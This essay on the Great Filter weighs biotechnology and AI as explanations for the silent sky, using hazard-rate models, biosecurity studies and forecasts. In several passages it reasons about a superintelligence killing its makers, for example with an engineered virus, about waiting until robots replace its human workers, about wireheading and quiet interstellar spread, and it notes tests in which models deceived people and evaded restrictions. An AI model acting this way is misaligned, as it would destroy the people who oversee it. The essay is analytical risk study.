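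Research on those useful molecules also makes the dangerous organism easier to build. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, notes that laboratories have already built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. It warns that further progress could lower the cost of a mirror organism and increase the number of people able to attempt one. This is the indirect route that Bostrom describes. Some scientists may try despite the warnings, because they doubt the danger, trust containment or want a weapon, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a RAND report. A single success could be catastrophic, so everyone who is ever able to build a mirror organism has to refrain.

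### Why a few exceptions matter

A civilisation can abstain from a technology only if all its members do, which makes abstaining hard and supports the premise that every intelligent species would develop biotechnology and AI. But even a small fraction of abstaining civilisations would be enough to produce a sky with visible life. Suppose a million civilisations reach our stage and one in a thousand refuses the deadly technology for good. A thousand civilisations then survive it, and an empty sky is very unlikely unless each has less than about a 0.3 per cent chance of expanding.

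A defender of the late filter must therefore hold either that almost no species abstains or that abstaining keeps a species at home. The second option has some support. A species that gave up AI might lack the machines it needed to settle other stars, and Garrett expects AI to be an important tool for spreading beyond one planet. A government strict enough to suppress a technology everywhere might also forbid emigration, because it could not inspect a laboratory several light years away. That would give Hanson's world government a specific motive for banning colonists.

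But a species has to abstain only until it has colonies beyond the reach of a disaster at home, so it matters how long such colonies take to establish.

### Which comes first?

Sotos expects species to develop advanced biotechnology before they settle other star systems. He assumes interstellar travel is far harder, and that individuals want to stay alive much more than they want to emigrate. He also thinks twentieth-century Earth was typical in that medicine and public health improved before genetic engineering arrived, so the population grew large, dense and mobile while it still lived on one planet. Sotos builds on a 2013 paper by Cooper, who expected biotechnology and spaceflight to appear at about the same time. The two views are compatible, since a species can reach orbit long before it can live around another star.

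Physics gives a reason to expect that a species on any planet would develop biotechnology before interstellar travel. A spacecraft moving at a tenth of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10^14 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, roughly the energy released by 100,000 tons of TNT. At a hundredth of the speed of light it would have a hundredth of that energy, but would take more than four centuries to reach the star nearest the Sun. Changing a gene takes no more energy than ordinary chemistry. Living cells also contain tools that a species can adapt, as scientists did with the gene editor CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial defence against viruses.

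Garrett compares superintelligence with self-sufficient colonies on other planets, which are much easier to establish than colonies around other stars. He notes predictions that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but thinks a lasting settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or even centuries. He believes other civilisations will follow the same pattern, because AI can improve itself almost without physical constraints, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment.

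Garrett understates how much AI depends on chip factories and large amounts of electricity. A better reason to expect AI before distant settlement, as he does, is that such settlement requires AI. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a machine that mines and builds there cannot wait for instructions from home. Any species that sends self-copying probes must already have made machines that act capably on their own. Such machines might still fall well short of superintelligence, however, and living settlers could make many of the decisions themselves.

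For colonies closer to the home planet, the order could easily vary. The gap that Garrett describes may be less than a century, and different research spending could close it. Sotos points out that colonisation is easiest where habitable planets lie close together. A species with a second habitable world nearby would have a strong reason to develop spaceflight early, and might have a self-sufficient colony before it had advanced computers. Distance would protect that colony well against a plague, but less well against a hostile superintelligence, which could build its own spacecraft.

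## Could biotechnology end nearly every civilisation?

Biotechnology could explain why we see no other civilisations only if it destroyed species before they settled far from home. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper argues that this would happen very early. He expects any species that reaches its space-faring age to work out its own genetic chemistry almost immediately, with the same computers it used to build rockets. Some individual would then use that knowledge to design an "omnicidal pathogen", one that kills everybody.

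If biotechnology puts mass destruction within the reach of small groups, as Joy feared, any one of thousands or millions of people could destroy a civilisation. Cooper and Sotos each tried to calculate how long a species could last under those conditions.

### Cooper's model

Cooper's model, as Sotos reports it, has a population of ten billion that grows by 2 per cent a year. Each person has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population. In the model, the species survives for 8,000 years on average.

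These inputs do not seem to give the figure of 8,000 years. Ten billion people with those odds would release about a thousand agents in the first year, and 34 halvings in quick succession would leave nobody. If some people did survive the first wave, the population would settle at just under 300,000. At that size, releases come 35 years apart on average, which is how long a population growing at 2 per cent a year takes to double and make up the loss. The figure must depend on some further assumption, so it is weak evidence. The model does account for the potential attackers killed in each attack, which Sotos's model leaves out.

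### Sotos's model

Sotos reduced the problem to two quantities. E is the number of actors in a civilisation who are able to end it with biotechnology, and P is the chance that any given one of them does so in a given year. An actor refrains for one year with probability 1 − P. If the actors decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain for y years is

(1 − P)^(Ey)

For small P this is very close to e^(−EPy). EP is therefore the civilisation's hazard rate, the chance per year that a surviving civilisation will end. Among civilisations with the same hazard rate, half are gone after about 0.7/(EP) years, and the average lifetime is about 1/(EP) years. Sotos shows that L in the Drake equation must be less than 1/(EP), and other dangers can only shorten it further.

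In one of his cases, a civilisation has a million capable actors, each with a one in a billion chance per year of using the power. Any one of them would seem harmless, but together they give a hazard rate of 0.001 per year and a median lifetime of about 700 years. The number of surviving civilisations therefore halves every 700 years, and after 80 halvings, or about 56,000 years, only one in 10^24 remains. That would leave none in the observable universe, even if every one of its roughly 10^21 stars had started with a civilisation.

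Although 56,000 years is short compared with the age of the Galaxy, it may be longer than a civilisation needs to start spreading through space. Suppose that a million civilisations reach our stage, and that about three of them can expand without contradicting the empty sky we see. With a hazard rate of 0.001 a year, it takes about 12,700 years for the number of survivors to fall to three. Hanson thought that small self-copying spacecraft might be possible within a few centuries, and 74 per cent of the civilisations would still be alive after 300 years. Biotechnology would need a hazard rate of about 0.04 a year to leave only three survivors by then. At that rate, half of all civilisations would die within about 16 years of acquiring the technology.

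### How many people could do it?

To help choose E, Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found that about 180,000 people had written five or more papers in the relevant field. He concluded that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how people behave. The table gives the median lifetime, 0.7/(EP), for several values of E and P.

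| Capable actors (E) | P = one in a billion | P = one in 100 million | P = one in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700,000 years | 70,000 years | 7,000 years |
| 180,000 | 3,900 years | 390 years | 39 years |
| 1,000,000 | 700 years | 70 years | 7 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on two unknown numbers, one of which is E, the number of people able to make an agent that ends a civilisation. Authorship is a weak proxy for E, because a biologist can publish for a whole career without learning to make a pathogen. Papers also have many authors, each of whom may understand only part of the work. Nobody has shown that even the most skilled virologist could make a civilisation-ending agent, so E may at present be zero. But counting authors leaves out company and military scientists who do not publish, as well as anyone whom better tools might make capable in future.

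P is even harder to estimate. Measuring a chance of one in a billion per year directly would require watching a million capable people for a thousand years just to expect one attack. Past terrorism is a poor guide because most attackers want some of their own side to survive.

### Would AI create more capable actors?

Much of the current concern about biological weapons is about AI, which might raise E quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders its reporters ask in private say their greatest worry is a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. The article calls this plausible but not likely. An international group of experts warned in April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

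Experimental evidence on beginners is less alarming, though it already lags behind the technology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model work with viruses. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty was wide, ranging from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

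The models in that trial dated from the middle of 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological security, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found that it outscored human experts on specialist biology tests. The testers thought that the model's refusals would probably limit how much it helped novices, but that it might still help experienced people to plan. High scores on written tests do not show how much a beginner could do in a laboratory. The trial was designed to measure the gap between the two, and found that it was large.

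How long the gap will last is disputed. Many assessments assume that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily get from instructions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that this barrier is weaker than assumed. One of its cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined individual can master difficult procedures, but success in chemistry may not carry over to virology, and one success reveals little about how many others tried and failed.

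Another view is that AI will matter most to people who are already skilled. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says that AI adds to expertise but does not replace it. She is currently most concerned about states and institutions with experienced scientists and suitable laboratories, according to Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek news report from October 2026. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins.

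In Sotos's model, E could rise by a factor of thousands if AI turns many beginners into capable attackers. If AI mainly strengthens professional teams, E would rise slowly, and most of the new actors would work for governments that don't want to kill their own populations. P, the chance of deliberately ending civilisation, would therefore be lower, although the teams' weapons might be more dangerous than anything an amateur could make.

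Some researchers have tried to estimate the yearly risk that a given AI capability would create. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI added ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a dangerous virus. It estimates that, if a study of the other practical steps also found a significant effect, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. This estimate is highly uncertain, according to the report, and an epidemic would take much less to cause than the end of a civilisation.

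### What defence does to the formula

Sotos can answer the objection that a species able to engineer diseases can also engineer vaccines, because he defines E to include only people able to end civilisation. This excludes anyone whose attack would fail against the available defences. Better defences therefore make E smaller, and the conclusion still holds for whoever remains. But then the number of people who publish papers cannot stand in for E, because that number does not depend on how good the defences are.

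Adding the chance that an attempt succeeds makes the role of defence explicit. Suppose that a million people each have a one in a billion chance per year of making an attempt, but only one attempt in a thousand ends the civilisation. The hazard rate falls from one in a thousand per year to one in a million, and the median lifetime rises to about 700,000 years. About 37 per cent of civilisations would last a million years, which Hanson thought was ample time to begin expanding. Defences that failed against one attempt in a thousand would therefore be enough to keep biotechnology from being a Great Filter.

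Defence on Earth is not yet close to that standard. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a 2025 report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, which found that biology currently favours the attacker. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has failed to cover.

Speed is one of the weaknesses. The Group of Seven has endorsed the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Coller, in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, thinks this may be too slow for an engineered agent. The target is based on a natural disease that emerges among animals in a particular place. The first sign of an attack might be sick people, and within 100 days the disease might have spread around the world. Coller is worried partly because AI can now design working viruses. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and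 the Arc Institute reported using AI to design hundreds of viruses, sixteen of which worked. These viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people.

The same article gives a reason for optimism. In 2020, scientists designed a candidate Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and the United States had doses by the end of the year. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacture, which governments can prepare for in advance. Kaelber expects the near-term danger from AI to resemble known pandemic threats, and would start by improving defences against known viruses. AI can also aid defence, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) recommends that the United States invest in it for disease surveillance, diagnosis and medical countermeasures.

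Other defences are meant to reduce the number of people who can attempt an attack. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal to restrict the most sensitive biological data to legitimate scientists while leaving most data open. A bill before the United States Senate would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Experts expect such measures to reduce the risk considerably. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. This estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected AI to match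 the team only after 2030, but a follow-up test found that it already had. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA, the specialists' estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

These are opinions about events that have never happened, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But they suggest that the hazard rate depends heavily on policy. If two measures can cut the risk on one planet by almost three quarters, civilisations across the Galaxy are unlikely to all face the same risk.

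Coller supports the Senate bill but warns that screening would have to fail only once. This is true if the aim is to prevent every attack. But a civilisation could still survive an attack through early detection, isolation or treatment, so the attack would end it only if all of these failed too.

### Actors who influence one another

Sotos's formula multiplies the chances of individual actors, which is valid only if their decisions are independent. But the same war or political movement might push many people towards violence at the same time. Attacks would cluster in a few bad years, and more years would pass without any. At the extreme, a million actors who always made the same decision would pose no more risk than one of them, and the median lifetime of a civilisation would be 700 million years instead of 700.

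People also learn from attacks that fail. A civilisation that survives a clumsy attempt will probably watch its laboratories more closely, which may make the next attack harder. But a failed attack could instead show others what to improve, which would raise the risk.

The hazard rate is also unlikely to stay constant for 56,000 years. Sotos's case may understate the risk in the early centuries if cheaper tools keep increasing E. It may overstate the risk over longer periods, since a hazard rate that kept falling fast enough would let some civilisations survive indefinitely.

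### Civilisations with different risks

The figure of one survivor in 10^24 depends on the assumption that every civilisation has the same hazard rate, which there is little reason to expect. One species may train millions of biologists, while another may license a few hundred. Some may live in crowded cities and others in scattered groups that rarely meet. Even a modest difference in how often individuals turn to mass violence would change P.

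Suppose that hazard rates vary between civilisations according to an exponential distribution, with the same average of 0.001 a year. In this distribution, low values are the most common, and a minority of civilisations have rates several times the average. For a civilisation with hazard rate h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). Averaging this over all civilisations, with m as the mean hazard rate, gives the share still alive:

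1/(1 + mt)

After 56,000 years, mt is 56 and the share that survives is 1/57, or about 2 per cent. Out of a million civilisations, about 17,500 would survive, whereas if they all faced the same risk, almost certainly none would.

The average risk at the start is the same in both cases, but when risk varies between civilisations, those at highest risk die first. After 56,000 years, nearly all the survivors are civilisations that had unusually low hazard rates from the beginning, so the decline slows. It would take about 333 million years to reduce a million civilisations to three, compared with 12,700 years if they all had the same risk. Reducing them to one in 10^24 of the original number would take far longer than the present age of the universe.

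The exponential distribution is only an illustration, and it favours survival by allowing some hazard rates to be almost zero. If no civilisation could reduce its rate below one in ten thousand a year, no more than about three in a million would survive for 127,000 years, however much the rates varied above that minimum. A biological Great Filter therefore requires a minimum hazard rate that no civilisation can get below while it remains at home. Sotos's argument that every species wants cures may explain why they all acquire biotechnology, but it does not explain why none of them learns to handle it safely.

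Sotos says that variation *within* a civilisation has the opposite effect. Suppose a civilisation has a million actors capable of ending it, whose average chance of doing so is one in a million per year. If they all have the same chance, the civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the year. If one is certain to end it and the rest are harmless, the average is unchanged, but the civilisation has no chance of surviving. The effect is negligible when the total risk is as small as 0.001 a year.

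The two results differ because one attacker can end a civilisation, but the sky is empty only if every civilisation fails. Uneven risks among a civilisation's members therefore make it less safe, while uneven risks among civilisations make it more likely that some survive.

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Cooper's omnicidal pathogen would exterminate a species, while Sotos's model concerns the end of its technical civilisation. Most forecasts are about much smaller disasters. The epidemic in the expert survey kills 100,000 people, about one in 80,000 of those now alive. At the higher estimate of 1.5 per cent a year, such an epidemic becomes more likely than not within about 46 years. Even so, this forecast is almost no evidence about whether humanity would survive a far worse one.

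In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 forecasters with strong records about several threats to humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological risks less likely than either AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. They made these forecasts before most of the recent progress in AI, so they might now answer differently.

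Killing everyone is far harder than killing most people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's study of whether an AI could deliberately cause human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because a combination of pathogens could probably reach almost 100 per cent lethality. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. Vermeer thinks that extinction could not happen by accident, and that the attacker would have to keep acting after society began to collapse.

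That last condition is a problem for Cooper's lone attacker. An AI might continue without human support, but a person who releases a plague may die of it, and even if they survived, they would struggle to hunt down survivors on remote islands. One person might still succeed if the plague could reach isolated groups without further help, but that is a much stronger assumption than that one person could cause a terrible pandemic.

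If 800,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 925 years. At 0.1 per cent, recovery would take about 9,200 years. The survivors might need longer to rebuild their science than their population, and they would have fewer easily reached fuels and metals. The pathogen might also persist in animals and cause new outbreaks. Unless such obstacles were permanent, the plague would be only a delay on the timescale relevant to the Great Filter.

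A civilisation that recovers will face the same danger again, but it will also get another chance to found distant colonies. Suppose each cycle of growth and collapse takes 10,000 years and the civilisation has a 5 per cent chance of founding colonies in each one. Over a million years it would go through 100 cycles and have a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Such cycles would make civilisations harder to detect by radio. A species that could transmit for only 700 years in every 10,000 would be silent 93 per cent of the time, so a search would find far fewer signals than if such species transmitted continuously. However, the cycles would not explain the absence of colonies.

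## Could AI be the filter if AI itself would spread?

A plague that destroyed a civilisation would probably leave some people alive, and their descendants could rebuild. A hostile superintelligence could prevent this by hunting down survivors long after society had collapsed. But the AI would remain, and it could build spacecraft. Whether AI could be the Great Filter therefore depends largely on what it would do after its makers were gone.

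### Garrett's argument

Garrett assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and describes two ways AI could end them. The earlier danger is war, because rival groups will probably turn AI into a weapon before it surpasses them. AI makes decisions so quickly that a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended. If governments let AI take part in real-time defence decisions, this could lead to a nuclear war that destroys the AI along with its makers.

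A civilisation that avoids this war goes on to build superintelligence. Garrett thinks ordinary AI may need its living makers to keep it running, but superintelligence would not. It would improve itself faster than anyone could supervise, and its aims would be unlikely to match those of its makers. Living beings use energy and space that a system devoted to efficient computation could use instead, so it might treat them as a nuisance. It could kill them quickly, for example by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save them, because a living partner thinks slowly, needs complicated upkeep and soon decays.

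If a species had colonies on several planets and its AI destroyed the civilisation on one, the others might survive and learn from the failure. The species could also test dangerous systems on an isolated outpost. But Garrett expects superintelligence to arrive before such colonies can support themselves. He concludes that almost all technical civilisations collapse within 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable, and uses that range as the lifetime L in the Drake equation.

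For the other factors he takes 0.1 as the product of the three astronomical terms and another 0.1 as the product of the fractions for life, intelligence and technology. The second figure is optimistic, and he notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. Together they give

N ≈ 0.01 L

If L is between 100 and 200 years, the Galaxy holds only one or two communicating civilisations at a time, which Garrett points out is consistent with the fact that radio searches have found nothing. Leaked signals like ours would be hard to detect even from nearby stars, and finding a stronger beam from one of a handful of civilisations would require instruments that watch nearly the whole sky.

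### What the figures can and cannot explain

Garrett took L from his scenario, in which an AI catastrophe must come before a species settles other planets, rather than from measurement. The silence does not confirm his value, because the searches are also consistent with much longer lifetimes. If L were 10,000 years, N would be 100. If those 100 civilisations were scattered evenly over a disc 100,000 light years across, the nearest would typically be more than 4,000 light years away, and present searches would probably miss it.

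An average lifetime of 100 to 200 years also requires long-lived civilisations to be extremely rare. If most civilisations last 100 years and the rest last 100 million, as Sagan thought possible, the average stays below 200 years only if no more than one in a million lasts that long.

Explaining the absence of colonies is harder still. N is the number of civilisations alive at one time, but a colony can outlast the civilisation that founded it, so the relevant number is how many civilisations have ever existed. By Garrett's figures, a new one appears every hundred years, or 100 million over ten billion years. For there to be even a 5 per cent chance that none of them expanded, each one's chance of expanding must be no more than about three in 100 million.

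Garrett expects such consistent failure because he thinks AI changes a society faster than anything before it, so all technical civilisations will probably misjudge its effects. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) replies that calling this "probable" reflects our own outlook. Some species may be more cautious than humans or have fewer rivals. AI can be a Great Filter only if caution almost never works, perhaps because controlling a superintelligence is too difficult for any species.

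Evidence from Earth supports Garrett's order of events better than his outcome. Forecasts made in 2026 for when AI will outdo skilled professionals at nearly all intellectual work range from the next year or two to around mid-century. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that self-extending, AI-run industry in space is roughly 50 to 200 years away. In tests, leading models have deceived people and evaded restrictions, so misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend and would reject, is more than a theoretical worry. But some newer models have behaved better in such tests, and no AI has yet come close to destroying a civilisation. That one species can lose control of an AI is weak evidence that nearly every species will.

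### The AI that remains

Even if nearly every species lost control of its AI, the silence would still need explaining, because an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread visibly, as Katja Grace points out. Hanson made the same point in a parenthetical remark in a 2010 Overcoming Bias post, and that remark prompted Lewis's short essay *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. The filter stops matter from becoming "expanding, lasting life", and Lewis argues that a hostile AI spreading between the stars counts as such life. If AI had destroyed many civilisations like ours, we should see their AIs spreading, or not be here at all.

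Suppose a million civilisations build superintelligence and 999,000 of them die as a result. If their AIs then expand, the Galaxy will have had 999,000 machine expansions, plus whatever the thousand survivors do. This would be a catastrophe for the civilisations that died, but astronomers elsewhere would have as much to see as if every species had kept control of its AI.

Garrett describes machine civilisations as especially well suited to space travel because they could endure long journeys through a harsh environment. He then treats the absence of civilisations spanning many stars as further support for a Great Filter. But the superintelligence in his scenario would be a machine civilisation of this kind, so its absence needs explaining too. His conclusion mentions the end of machine civilisations along with their makers, yet the only cause he gives is a war fought before superintelligence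 exists.

Naudé (2023) also expects machines to be the ones that travel, arguing in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI. An AI would have had plenty of time to get here, since self-copying probes could cross the Galaxy in a couple of million years. In other galaxies, an AI that used most of the starlight would have to give off that energy as heat, and Ivliev cites an infrared survey that found no obvious case of such a galaxy.

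### Lewis's trade-off

Lewis also inferred from this objection that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead of us, the less they should expect the main danger to be AI that would spread. By the same reasoning, someone confident that such AI is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter lies behind us.

Let n again be the number of other civilisations at our stage whose expansion we could have noticed, and let q be the chance that each produces an AI that destroys it and then expands visibly. If n is 1,000 and q is 1 per cent, we should expect about ten expanding AIs, and if the civilisations' fates are independent, the chance of seeing none is about one in 23,000. We have seen none, so anyone who believes both figures has to give up at least one. If we require at least a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, n can be at most 28 when q is 10 per cent, and at most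 4 when q is 50 per cent.

We cannot tell from the silence alone whether n or q is small. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a 2014 LessWrong post, presents a similar choice in its title: either few civilisations reach our stage, or few of them manage to build an AI that expands.

None of this shows that AI is safe. In Lewis's illustration, a planet might have a one in a googol (10^100) chance of producing intelligent life, while a species that did arise had only a one in ten chance of surviving the development of superintelligence. The sky would be empty because intelligent life almost never arose, but humanity would still face a 90 per cent risk from AI. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of Lewis's essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, people around the Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to the dangers of AI, had always thought that hostile AI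 makes the puzzle of the filter worse, and they feared AI for other reasons.

Another commenter observed that if AI that spreads is not the late filter, a late filter would imply an unidentified danger much more likely to stop us than a hostile superintelligence.

The trade-off can also affect how we should treat warnings. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller considers a species that has evidence of both a late filter and a hostile AI but knows that at most one of these dangers can be real. He finds that it should possibly be more optimistic than if it had convincing evidence of only one. Suppose, for example, that its forecasters are either reliable, and warn only of a real danger, or so anxious that they always warn of both. A single warning must then come from reliable forecasters, so the danger is real, while two warnings must come from anxious ones and give no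 reason to expect either disaster. This result depends on the chance that the forecasters are unreliable. If the warnings rested on separate, well-tested evidence, the contradiction might instead mean that the two dangers can coexist.

### An AI with no use for other stars

The objection fails if the AIs do not spread. One commenter on Lewis's essay suggests an AI that "wireheads", or takes control of its own reward signal and holds it at the maximum. Such an AI might need only a small, well-protected machine and a power supply. Ivliev describes two related ideas about advanced civilisations in general. In John Smart's transcension hypothesis, they turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation. In the aestivation hypothesis, they lie dormant until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy, though critics dispute the physics and point to the drawbacks of waiting.

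An AI with no interest in other stars for their own sake could still have reasons to go there. It might want to keep a second copy of itself in case of an accident, stop a rival from arriving, or find fuel for when its own star burned out. Garrett's explanation for why a superintelligence would kill its makers is that they use energy and space. An AI with that motive would probably also want the energy and space around other stars, which makes it even less likely to stay at home.

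The AIs would also need similar aims. A misaligned AI gets its aims partly by accident, from flaws in how its makers built or trained it, and different flaws should produce different aims. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a million such AIs all had aims that kept them near home. Wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal, requires less coincidence than the alternatives because it might happen to any AI that learns from rewards. But the AI would have to destroy its makers before it lost interest in everything beyond its reward, or they could switch it off and try another design.

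### An AI that dies with its makers

An AI might be able to kill everyone before it could maintain its own power stations, mines and chip factories. Without people, it would run down and leave nothing to spread, as Dougan expects of all machines.

This version satisfies the condition about visible remains only during a limited period, when the AI is capable enough to cause extinction but still depends on the workers it would kill. A well-informed AI with long-term aims would wait until robots could replace them. The disaster is more likely if the AI has only short-term aims or does not understand what it depends on, or if someone uses it to design a weapon without caring what happens next.

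The risk during this period would have to be extreme to leave only about three survivors out of a million civilisations. If the period lasts 20 years, the hazard rate must be about 0.64 per year, which would kill half the civilisations within 13 months of entering it. A longer period allows a lower rate, but even over a century, half would have to die in the first five or six years. Progress in robotics would also have to be similarly slow everywhere, since any species that automated its factories first would skip the dangerous period. Such a species might still be destroyed by its AI, but the AI would survive.

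### War before superintelligence

The war Garrett describes also leaves no AI to spread, but survivors could rebuild, as they could after a nuclear war without AI. Faster decisions make war more likely to begin and harder to stop, but they do not increase the share of the population that a given number of warheads would kill.

AI could make war deadlier by helping to design new weapons, including pathogens, or by directing machines that hunt survivors. But the more capable these systems were, the more likely they would be to keep operating after their makers had died. The war would leave nothing visible only if it killed everyone and also stopped the machines that did the killing.

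To act as a filter, it would also have to happen in nearly every civilisation. Rivalry may push most governments to adopt AI before it is safe, but a civilisation could escape by keeping people in charge of its most destructive weapons, by having few such weapons, or by uniting before it built them. In *Don’t fear the Filter*, Alexander (2014) accepts that hostile AI in general might fit the requirements in theory, but finds it hard to believe that it would destroy almost every advanced civilisation.

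### Expansion near the speed of light

Another commenter on Lewis's essay suggested that the AIs do expand, but so fast that hardly anyone sees them coming. The first light from an expansion that begins d light years away arrives after d years. If the front moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, it arrives after d/v years. Observers in its path therefore have this many years of warning:

d × (1/v − 1)

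| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Warning at 100,000 light years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years |
| 0.99 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.999 | about 100 years |

At the highest speed in the table, a young civilisation could see the AI coming only shortly before the AI destroyed it, so at any given time it would probably see an empty sky.

Slower expansion lacks this advantage. A comment on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* describes a scenario in which the nearest AI is 100 million light years away and has been spreading for a billion years at a tenth of the speed of light, so it would only now be arriving. But by the formula above, light from its earliest works would have been reaching Earth for 900 million years, so the scenario is plausible only if those works are too faint or too few to notice.

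The commenters who discussed near-light travel did not agree on how a probe could stop at its destination. Several proposed magnetic braking, and one thought that gas and dust would destroy any ordinary probe at such a speed. A superintelligence might solve these problems. But for near-light travel to explain why we see no AI spreading, nearly every AI would also have to decide that the extra speed was worth the resources. An AI that spread at half the speed of light from a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years before it reached us.

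Speed also does not explain why Earth is still here, since a fast expansion could have crossed the Galaxy at any time in the past few billion years and ended life on Earth before humans evolved. Defenders answer that only people on untouched planets can ask why their planet was spared. A commenter objected that if such expansions were common, most civilisations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier than ours, before others had taken the available planets. How strongly humanity's late arrival supports this objection depends on how we should reason from our own existence.

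Even if nearly every expansion is this fast, the explanation doesn't require AI to be hostile. The commenter who proposed it noted that every civilisation could keep control of its AI, expand at the same speed and remain just as hard to see. The speed of the expansion would explain the silence, whether or not the AI's makers survived.

### AI that declines to expand

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov explains the silence without a disaster. Ivliev reports that Popov argued, in a May 2026 article in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, that civilisations become too complex for their members to manage and so hand more of their strategic decisions to AI. If a civilisation had wanted to colonise the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would advise against it. Its members could live on safely at home, and their AI would be well aligned or at least harmless.

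Ivliev, an independent researcher with a doctorate in mathematical economics, accepts that AI might discourage grand gestures, but replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. A civilisation that wanted to preserve its knowledge or survive a local disaster would have good reason to send copies elsewhere. He expresses the choice as an inequality. Let p be the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c the cost of a programme of backups. Sending them is rational if

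pV > c

In the inequality, the backups are certain to work, but unreliable ones could still be worth sending if c is small enough. Ivliev argues that c is tiny for a civilisation whose machines can already build, repair and launch equipment in space without help from home. A 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. About 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light years, so one launch a year would supply a probe for each of them in 10,000 years. If each successful probe used local materials to make two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to slow down and the difficulty of making a 10-kilogram machine that can still build anything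 after a journey of centuries. Heavier probes would need more resources, but a civilisation with large industries in space could still build and launch them.

Popov's explanation can account for an empty sky only if nearly every AI that makes such decisions keeps rejecting even this modest insurance for as long as its civilisation lasts. Ivliev considers universal refusal a strong assumption because independent civilisations need not share values. One old civilisation that sent probes could seed a large region. Popov's reasoning may well describe many civilisations, but a rational AI that served a population eager to explore would help it to explore.

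### Quiet expansion

Ivliev expects the AIs that do expand to be hard to notice. They would use small probes that stay dormant for long periods, make a limited number of copies, transmit rarely and leave living planets alone. An AI would have reason to limit copying, since probes that multiplied without control could endanger the AI that sent them. Surveys that look for waste heat from whole galaxies would miss this kind of expansion.

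A hostile AI might also spread this way. It could destroy its makers, place a few machines around other stars and leave the sky looking as it does now. Quiet expansion weakens the objection from Hanson, Grace and Lewis, which assumes that an expanding AI would be visible.

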